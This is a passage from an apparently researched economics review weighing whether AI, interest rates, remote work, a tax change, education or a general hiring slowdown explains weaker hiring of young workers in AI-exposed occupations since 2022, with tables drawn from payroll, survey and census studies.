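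Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed occupations than in others. Departures from those occupations slowed about as much as elsewhere or more, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them.

Suppose a group of 100 young programmers normally loses 40 people a year and hires 40. If departures fall to 35 and hires fall to 31, the group shrinks by 4 per cent in a year, even though fewer people are leaving and nobody need have been dismissed. After three years at those rates, it is about 12 per cent smaller.

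A general slowdown in hiring could also hit exposed occupations harder for a reason unrelated to AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. When all employers hire less, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds falls more in graduate jobs because more of them are still trying to enter those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that mostly don't require a degree. That weakens the objection, although their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is smaller and its figures fluctuate more.

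Government records support the finding about hiring. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These records don't include occupations, so the paper compares industry-state groups, such as software publishing in one state and restaurants in another. In the fifth of groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22 to 24 year olds fell by 12 per cent, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. Fewer hires were the main cause of the fall, and the pattern appeared in most sectors of the economy.

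The 12 per cent refers to employment. The hiring rate, which is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, had largely recovered by early 2025. Tucker attributes this recovery to the smaller number of people employed. For example, an industry that employs 1,000 young people and hires 400 a year has a rate of 40 per cent. If it later employs 880 and hires 352, the rate is 40 per cent again, but there are 48 fewer openings a year.

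The timing in Tucker's study is harder to interpret. Hires fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Some may have hired less because they expected AI to save labour, but the fall could also have had another cause that coincided with the release. Tucker finds some evidence that trends had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

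In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, Atkinson and Yamco used the Current Population Survey to examine what was behind the drop. The survey interviews the same people in successive months, so the economists could track moves between work, unemployment and being outside the labour force. Young workers in the most exposed third of occupations had not become more likely to lose their jobs. The job-finding rate for unemployed young people in that group moved in line with the rates for other groups.

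The change was among people who had just entered the labour force, many of them probably straight from education. The rate at which young entrants found work in the most exposed occupations within their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. In the least exposed occupations, it held steady. Atkinson and Yamco point out that unemployment figures by occupation do not capture this decline. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer cannot be counted as an unemployed programmer.

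Some evidence also points to layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and colleagues on California unemployment insurance claims, which suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. But California has an unusually large technology industry, and the national payroll data do not show higher layoff rates for young workers in exposed jobs.

### Automating and complementary use

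If AI is causing the fall in hiring, hiring should fall most in jobs where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. Telling Claude to format a document, or repeatedly pasting in error messages for it to fix, counts as automating use. Working through several drafts with Claude, asking it to explain a concept or having it check finished work counts as complementary use.

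The researchers then related each occupation's change in employment to its automating, complementary and overall use of AI, considering all three measures at the same time. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use. A standard deviation measures how widely occupations differ from the average.

| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
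|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

If two occupations had the same complementary and overall use, but one was a standard deviation higher in automating use, young people's employment grew by about 10 points less in that one. The link with automating use weakens steadily with age and is not statistically significant after 30. Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026 gave a similar estimate for the youngest group, −8.4 points.

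This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, because a general slump would not obviously produce it. It is not proof, since work that is easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad or to ordinary software. Some of the classifications also look odd. For example, general maintenance workers are among the occupations with the highest share of complementary use, probably because so few conversations concern their work. However, the results were similar without the occupations that had little Claude use.

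Complementary AI, which helps people do their jobs, does not seem to reduce junior employment, but there is no good evidence that it increases junior employment either. The table's estimate for the youngest group, +1.6, is too small to distinguish from zero, and it turns slightly negative in the newer data. Only workers over 40 show a statistically significant gain.

### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they cannot show whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. The firms in the ADP data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check this directly and instead compared states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of 22 to 25 year olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 per cent, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lightest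 use. By region, the fall was about 21 per cent in the West, 13 per cent in the Northeast, 9 per cent in the Midwest and 7 per cent in the South. States that use a lot of AI also tend to have large technology industries, so this comparison may partly reflect that industry's troubles.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted generative AI with other firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for people to build generative AI into its business. After adoption, junior employment fell in these firms relative to the others, mainly because adopters slowed their junior hiring. Senior employment in adopting firms continued to grow.

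Baird and colleagues found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. This seems to contradict Raymond and Dillon, who found that Copilot reduced technical hiring, especially for junior jobs with a lot of coding.

One possible explanation is that firms choose when to adopt Copilot. A software company that has just won a large contract may buy Copilot and recruit ten graduates in the same month because it has more work to do. A simple comparison would then associate Copilot with more hiring, even if the company would have recruited twelve graduates without it. Raymond and Dillon largely avoid this problem by using contract review dates, so their finding, though imprecise, deserves more weight as causal evidence.

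Denmark offers the clearest case of AI adoption without a visible loss of jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in exposed occupations about their chatbot use and their employers' policies, then linked the answers to official employment records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours worked, and no decline in employment specific to workplaces that had adopted AI. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly used chatbots for separate questions and drafts. The findings are good evidence against a large early effect in Denmark, but they do not measure the effects of coding agents since then.

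Results elsewhere in Europe are also mixed. In Britain, *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI had reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption raised productivity in European firms without reducing employment in the short run. These findings are compatible because a firm can replace two junior posts with two senior ones without changing its total employment.

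Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several other problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters:

- Measurement is poor. If employees at a "non-adopting" firm use ChatGPT on their own accounts, both groups are really using AI and the difference between them shrinks.
- Firms may act in advance. A manager who stops recruiting in January because an AI system is due in June makes the firm look as if it had low hiring before adoption, which hides part of the effect.
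- Adopters affect their rivals. If a firm with AI cuts its prices and takes customers from a firm without it, the second firm may hire fewer people. The comparison then makes adoption look better for employment than it is.

### Why payroll data show a larger gap than surveys

The American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap than the ADP records, even though it covers the whole country and is large enough to divide young workers by occupation. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so there may have been no gap. The survey's results stop in 2024, while the ADP gap grew to about 20 points by mid-2026.

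Differences in which workers the ADP sample and the survey cover explain little of this. The ADP sample contains only full-time employees, but limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees still leaves a gap of 1.9 points.

The industries matter more, as the next table shows. It gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25.

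| Sector | Share of young workers in the survey | Share in ADP | Gap in the survey | Gap in ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

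The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, the sector that matters most to computing graduates because it includes software companies, consultancies and banks. ADP also has a larger share of its young workers there, which enlarges its overall gap, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect is small. Giving the ADP sectors the survey's weights reduces their average gap only from about 13 to 11 points.

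Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment there grew in the most exposed occupations and fell in the least exposed, while in the ADP data it grew in both. Part of the reason is that in 2024 the Census Bureau improved its estimates of immigration and revised the weights it gives respondents to make the survey represent the country. The bureau advises users to avoid comparing totals across years where possible, but measuring employment growth requires that comparison. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the overall gap among full-time employees rose from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which still leaves about 9 points unexplained.

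The choice of firms may account for some of the rest. Employment in the main ADP sample grew by 6.3 per cent, about twice the national rate, and the sample misses any young people who now join new, small companies instead of large ones. The results are similar when firms can enter and leave the sample, but this doesn't fully rule out the problem because ADP has few very small clients. Start-ups built around AI may not hire many beginners anyway, since the evidence that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests they have smaller and more senior teams.

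The monthly Current Population Survey is more recent, but its sample is too small to settle the question. It includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and employment estimates for such small groups often change by 20 per cent or more between months. Atkinson and Yamco reduced this noise by using 12-month averages and wider groups. They found that the employment share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

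Young people's employment in exposed jobs has probably weakened across the country, but 19 per cent is likely too high as a national figure. It may be about right for young people in professional and technology firms.

### Why new graduates' unemployment has not jumped

In September 2026, several news reports said that AI had not yet hurt recent graduates, citing Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). The paper uses the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. It focuses on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the labour market and their unemployment rate is almost two percentage points higher than during the rest of the year.

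The unemployment rate among recent college graduates was 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, higher than the 6.3 per cent of summer 2022 but lower than the 7.8 per cent of summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one, the rate rose by nearly two percentage points, but summer 2026 still did not stand out.

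Fairlie and Wu then checked whether unemployment had risen more among recent graduates than among older graduates or young people without a degree. If graduates' unemployment rate rises by one percentage point while a comparison group's rises by 0.8 points, only the remaining 0.2 points could be due to something specific to new graduates. Fairlie and Wu found no statistically significant relative increase in either comparison.

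Fairlie and Wu's result is weaker than the headlines suggested because of the years they compared. They set the summer of 2026 against the four previous summers because they thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect to show. But only the summer of 2022 came before ChatGPT. If firms began to hire fewer graduates in 2023, as the payroll data suggest, the summers of 2023 to 2025 already include part of the effect, so 2026 may not stand out from them. Over a longer period, unemployment among recent graduates has risen, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6 per cent in early 2026, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

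Even so, the unemployment rate can stay stable while many exposed jobs are lost, because it counts people as employed whichever jobs they find. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample were in the more exposed occupations. Employment in those occupations then fell by 11 per cent, a loss of about 6 jobs, while employment in the other occupations rose by 10 per cent, a gain of about 4. Overall, the age group lost only about 2 jobs in every 100.

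*Class of 2026* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank EPI, also reports that the occupations young graduates tend to enter have gained jobs, but growth in an occupation's total does not show how many of the new jobs went to beginners. In all of these data sets, a computer science graduate who wanted to be a developer but became a sales assistant counts as employed, as does a mathematics graduate who chose teaching over data analysis.

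### From a gap between groups to an effect of AI

The 19 per cent shortfall measures how far young people's work has shifted between occupations, so it overstates how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose AI led 6 of the 57 young people in exposed jobs to take less exposed jobs instead. The exposed group would shrink to 51 and the other group would grow from 43 to 49. The method used for the headline figure would give a shortfall of about 21 per cent, although all 100 people would still have jobs. Each person who moves counts twice, as a loss in the exposed group and as a gain in the group it is compared with.

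The comparison can also miss effects that AI has on all occupations. If managers in every occupation postponed junior hiring while they waited to see what AI could do, employment would fall by a similar amount in both groups and no gap would appear. If AI made the economy grow faster and employers hired more people everywhere, the gap would not reflect that either.

Attributing the gap to AI assumes that exposed and less exposed occupations would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The age pattern and the link with using AI to automate tasks make this assumption more believable, but exposed jobs also differ in ways unrelated to AI, such as education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated a causal effect. Raymond and Dillon's study is stronger evidence of cause, but it covers only one early coding assistant, during one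 year, at firms that already paid for GitHub.

None of these studies separates graduates by degree subject. Figures for young software developers include people who studied physics or never went to university, and leave out computing graduates who failed to become developers.

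## Other causes of weak hiring, and how far they explain it

Several other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have led employers to hire fewer beginners. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March. A new tax rule had made software development more expensive, the pandemic hiring boom was ending, and many companies were making remote work permanent. Many of the young people who have looked for work since ChatGPT's release were also students when the pandemic closed schools and universities.

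Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by adding controls to their comparison of the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. With a control for interest rates, for example, they in effect compare occupations whose employment usually reacts similarly to interest rates. If higher rates caused the gap in employment growth between the two groups, the gap should shrink. The table shows this gap for 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026.

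| Control | Gap (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Only the control for education makes a large difference. But a gap can also remain after a control is added because the control measures the other cause poorly, so each explanation needs further evidence.

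### Higher interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and investors less willing to wait years for a profit. Both effects hurt software companies that pay developers now for products that will earn money much later. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher interest rates, rather than AI, explain most of the fall in young people's employment. They are economists at Google, which sells AI systems.

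Their main evidence is the timing. Job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. By June 2023, almost half of the total fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Yet OpenAI did not let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it released a business version of ChatGPT only that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

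Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a freeze on all hiring can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 starts with 400 workers. After a year, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have joined, so the group has shrunk by 25 per cent to 300. Older groups stay the same size because as many people age into them as age out.

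This weakens the age pattern as evidence of AI's effect on hiring, but it doesn't explain why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations. Interest rates could explain that difference. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

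Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, reacts strongly to rates but has little AI exposure. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies, so the nearly identical figures in the first two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they seem.

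Tucker's Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, used a different method and also found that exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. It estimated that such changes up to 2023 might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025. The estimate leaves out rate changes that were expected, so the full effect of higher rates could be larger. But the unexpected changes did not explain the rapid fall in hires when ChatGPT was released.

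In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that when they controlled for firm-wide changes, the decline became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI. Interest rates do not explain the later decline well, because they stabilised and then fell while the gap continued to widen.

### The end of the pandemic boom

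Young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was also diverging before 2022. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, according to payroll records from firms that ADP has covered since 2018. By mid-2026, relative employment had fallen by about 30 points from that peak.

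The rise was partly due to hiring falling less in exposed jobs, many of which people could do from home, than in less exposed ones during the first months of the pandemic. The first 13 points of the later fall cancelled the pandemic rise, and by November 2022 the two groups were back in roughly the same relative position as before the pandemic. The remaining 17 points came after that.

If hiring had simply been returning to normal, it would have stopped falling when it reached its normal level. It might have dropped below that level for a while, because a company that hired 50 graduates in 2021 but needed only 30 could hire fewer than usual in the following years. But that surplus should shrink as people leave or are promoted, and the gap was still growing more than three years later.

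The decline began before ChatGPT's release, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also found that conditions in exposed jobs had begun to worsen before then. An analysis that starts at the mid-2020 peak will attribute to AI a fall that would have happened anyway. Starting in November 2022 avoids most of this problem, but the two groups had grown at different rates over the previous four years and might have continued to do so even without AI.

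Employment in the information sector, which includes software publishers, fell by 8.5 per cent between 2023 and 2026, according to EPI, but this mostly reversed an earlier boom and left employment only 2 per cent below its 2019 level. The sector employs just 2.3 per cent of young college graduates. About 10 per cent work in the broader group of high-tech industries, where employment has fallen by only 0.7 per cent since 2023.

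When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, the gap for young workers became only slightly smaller. The end of the technology boom therefore can't explain the decline across all jobs exposed to AI. It may still explain much of the decline in software jobs, which matters more to a computer science graduate. Leaving those jobs out of the analysis doesn't show why they became scarcer.

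### The tax change for software

The same problem arises with Section 174 of the US tax code. Until 2022, companies could deduct the whole cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid it. They then had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad.

Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of the cost in the first year, because the rule treated the spending as if it had begun halfway through the year. That left a taxable profit of $900,000. At a rate of 21 per cent, the company owed $189,000 in tax, with no money left to pay it. It could deduct the rest of the cost in later years if it survived. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025.

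The tax change could well have reduced hiring of programmers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap also exists outside technology firms and computer occupations. The rule treats the salaries of beginners and experienced workers the same way, so it would hurt beginners more only because a company short of cash stops hiring before it cuts staff. Developer postings have recovered since early 2025, but mostly for senior positions, whereas cheaper development should have helped beginners too. The tax change may have deepened the fall in software jobs in 2022 and 2023, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of higher interest rates.

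### Remote work

Beginners need more help than experienced staff, and it is harder to give them that help from a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, express this in a simple model in which a junior employee adds

ηF_J − φF_S

to the firm's output. Here ηF_J is the value of the junior's own work, φ (phi) is the fraction of a senior colleague's time that the junior takes up, and F_S is the value of that time. If a junior does work worth $70,000 a year and needs a tenth of the time of a senior whose time is worth $200,000, the junior adds $50,000. If remote work raises the fraction to a fifth, the junior adds only $30,000. Remote work may also slow down learning, so the firm has to wait longer for the junior to become a senior.

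Lambert and Schindler tested the idea with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work, and the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). Software developers and accountants rank near the top of both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. In a study that looks only at AI exposure, the effects of remote work may therefore appear to be effects of AI.

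The next table shows how many percentage points the junior share of new hires fell between 2017–19 and 2023–25 for each standard deviation of exposure. In the second column of figures, the researchers estimated the effects of AI and remote work together.

| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by occupation and state | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by occupation and state | −1.34 | −0.41 |
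| Remote work, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, by firm | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When AI and remote work are analysed together, the estimate for AI shrinks by about 70 per cent and the estimate for remote work by only about 16 per cent. Most comparisons for individual countries show a similar pattern, although in Britain both effects remain significant in comparisons between occupations.

Exposure scores measure remote work only indirectly, so Lambert and Schindler also looked at whether firms had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. Firms that had advertised such jobs later shifted their hiring and job advertisements away from beginners by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with firms in similarly exposed lines of work. They did not run an equivalent test for firms that had adopted AI.

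One company's hiring supports the explanation that remote work discourages employers from hiring young workers. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, report that a Fortune 500 company hired fewer inexperienced people when the pandemic closed its offices and more when they reopened, but continued to prefer experienced staff for teams spread over several locations. A general economic slowdown would not explain this difference between teams at the same company. People who sat near their colleagues also received more feedback, and young workers lost the most from working apart.

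Emanuel and colleagues estimate from national survey data that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Much of that period came before companies used AI widely, so the estimate is weak evidence about 2025 or 2026. The rise was also small, from 3.1 per cent in 2017–19 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–25 among graduates under 29.

Remote work explains much less in the payroll data. In the first table, controlling for it with Lambert and Schindler's measure reduces the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

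The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and defined junior hires by position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and defined them by age. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer may be junior by the first definition but not by the second. Peter Cappelli, a management scholar who thinks remote work harms beginners, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's paper had still not convinced him because its measures of remote work, and especially of AI, were too indirect. In Lambert and Schindler's simulations, random errors in the AI scores rarely made an effect of AI look like an effect of remote work. But the actual errors may not be random. The scores could, for example, be consistently too high for occupations where employers have been slow to use AI.

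Remote work and AI may also act together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work split junior jobs into separate, digitally recorded tasks that AI could then take over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work did make way for AI, some of AI's effect would not have happened without it, so dividing the decline between the two causes makes less sense.

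### Education as a cause or a channel

The most exposed occupations employ many more graduates than the least exposed ones. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree in 2017, the gap fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. Which estimate is better depends on why education matters.

Employers may have become less keen to hire young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Hiring would then weaken across all graduate jobs, and AI exposure would look harmful merely because exposed jobs tend to require degrees. In that case, the 9-point estimate would be closer to the truth. The pandemic may be one such reason, since it disrupted schools and universities and may have left graduates less well prepared. Growth in the number of graduates may also matter.

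But education may instead be the channel through which AI affects jobs. Language models are good at using codified knowledge, the kind people write down and teach formally, and occupations that need a lot of it also tend to require degrees. If education is the channel, controlling for it removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, and the 18-point estimate is better.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure codified knowledge directly and found that young people's employment had grown more slowly in occupations that rely on it. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the share of graduates. One would expect this if the two measures largely overlap, so the result does not show which of them matters.

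The estimate with the education control also rests on limited evidence. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 per cent, so that group contains no job with educational requirements similar to those of software development. The result depends on which firms are included. Among firms that ADP has covered since 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which is not distinguishable from zero.

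In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, but the more exposed occupations have done only a little worse than the less exposed ones. This suggests that a mathematics graduate can't count on escaping the weak market by choosing a graduate job with a lower exposure score. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent have degrees, employment has grown in the least exposed jobs and fallen in the most exposed. Damage to graduates' schooling can't easily explain that difference, since most of these workers don't have degrees.

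The schooling explanation fits the steady widening of the gap better than interest rates do. People aged 22 to 25 in mid-2026 were about 16 to 19 when schools closed in spring 2020, while many of those aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were already at university when the closures began. If lost schooling is a major cause, the mid-2026 group should still be struggling in their late twenties, and later generations should do better. If AI is the main cause, people who were young children during the pandemic should face the same difficulty when they graduate.

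### Fewer hires throughout the economy

American employers in general are hiring less. In the year to April 2022, they hired an average of 4.4 people a month for every 100 employees, according to figures compiled by EPI. By the year to March 2026, the average had fallen by about a quarter to 3.3, a level last seen in 2013 and 2014. Over the same period, monthly departures fell from 4.0 to 3.3 per 100 employees, mainly because fewer people resigned.

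Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. It is comfortable for people who already have jobs but bad for those looking for their first one. When an experienced developer moves to another company, the old employer may promote someone to fill the vacancy and hire a graduate to replace the person promoted, but neither job opens up if the developer stays.

This explains why young people suffer most, but it doesn't by itself explain why they have done worse in jobs exposed to AI. EPI doubts that AI is the reason, because hiring has slowed across industries and slowed less in those where young graduates tend to work. Hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality.

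A second EPI analysis compared young people with and without degrees. Young graduates' jobs had an average AI exposure of 1.00 and young non-graduates' jobs −0.61, on a scale where the average occupation scores 0. If AI were behind the weak labour market, unemployment should have risen more among the graduates, but it rose by a similar amount in both groups. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that Ozimek and Goldschlag also found weaker employment among young adults with and without degrees.

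These comparisons are good evidence that AI has not caused most of the weakness in the youth labour market. They are weaker evidence about occupations exposed to AI, because unemployment figures exclude graduates who settle for other work, and non-graduates may have had separate problems, such as the sharp fall in restaurant hiring.

Job postings also point to a general slowdown. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in demand after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior positions in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Seniority in their data was based on job titles and descriptions. Lambert and Schindler looked instead at the years of experience employers asked for, and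 did find a shift away from beginners.

AI and a general hiring freeze can both weaken hiring at the same time. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, by Rodgers and Kassens, concludes that AI is making it harder for young people to get a first job in an economy that was already slowing. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds with jobs fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall at ages 25 to 64, CIO Dive reports. Rodgers and Kassens attributed roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs require, according to Higher Ed Dive. Training could solve a shortage of those skills more easily than it could solve the loss of beginners' work to AI.

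### The same pattern after two recessions

If a general slump can hurt young people in exposed jobs more than others, it should have done so in recessions before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen tested this with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators for 21 states. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, both in the most exposed fifth of industries and in all others. They used the same classification of industries for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

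Their measure takes the change in young people's employment in exposed industries minus the change in other industries, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. The table shows changes in the logarithm of employment, which are close to percentage changes when small. A value of −0.178 corresponds to a fall of about 16 per cent.

| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
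|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Relative decline of young workers in exposed industries | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The last row shows that young workers in these industries fell behind by nearly the same amount after 2001 and after 2008 as they have since 2022, so a relative decline of this size is not in itself evidence of an effect from AI. Perhaps employers in software, finance and professional services tend to keep their existing staff and stop recruiting whenever business is bad.

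The similarity doesn't show the cause is the same this time. The United States has not had an official recession since 2020, and declines of this size are unusual outside recessions. Meng and Chen calculated the same measure for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that began and ended outside the 2007–09 recession, and 95 per cent of the results lay between −0.084 and +0.083. So something unusual has happened since 2022, either in the whole economy or in these industries.

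Employment of older workers in exposed industries also changed differently this time. It fell by about 7 per cent in both earlier episodes, as one would expect when customers buy less, but this time it rose by about 2 per cent, although that rise could be due to chance. A fall in employment among young workers but not older ones is consistent with AI doing beginners' tasks, but also with companies keeping the staff they have.

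But employment of older workers in exposed industries also grew by 0.047 less than that of older workers in other industries. In 2001 there was almost no difference between the two groups, and in 2008–09 older workers in exposed industries did slightly better. Employment growth is now weaker in exposed industries than in the rest of the economy for both age groups, which could reflect AI, the end of the technology boom or both.

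The gap may also have more to do with differences between broad sectors than with AI exposure. Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure among industries 999 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. This almost never happened when they shuffled exposure across all industries, but it happened about 12 per cent of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors, such as finance. They also tried to test whether interest rates explained the gap, but their measure of sensitivity to rates was too weak to tell.

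The timing gives more support to AI as an explanation. In Meng and Chen's national figures, the relative decline averaged 0.076 from the start of 2023 to mid-2025, then 0.156 in the second half of 2025. In the Current Population Survey, which they used to compare occupations, it was 0.018 until June 2025 and 0.127 from July 2025 to September 2026. AI agents were becoming much more capable in this later period, long after interest rates had risen. However, the survey result is fragile. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, it shrank to 0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero.

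### Data that could separate the causes

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the decline in hiring up to 2023, and the tax change may have added to it in software. These factors are much less convincing as explanations for why the gap has widened since 2024. Remote work, pandemic schooling and AI are all plausible causes of that, and any cut in recruitment hits beginners hardest. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but the available data do not support a precise estimate of how much.

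In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), but no harm specific to workplaces with AI. This suggests another cause, at least in the early years, and shows why it matters to observe AI adoption directly. American evidence points toward AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, and that tasks AI can do were disappearing from junior job advertisements within the same occupation. Higher interest rates would not obviously explain why those particular tasks disappeared.

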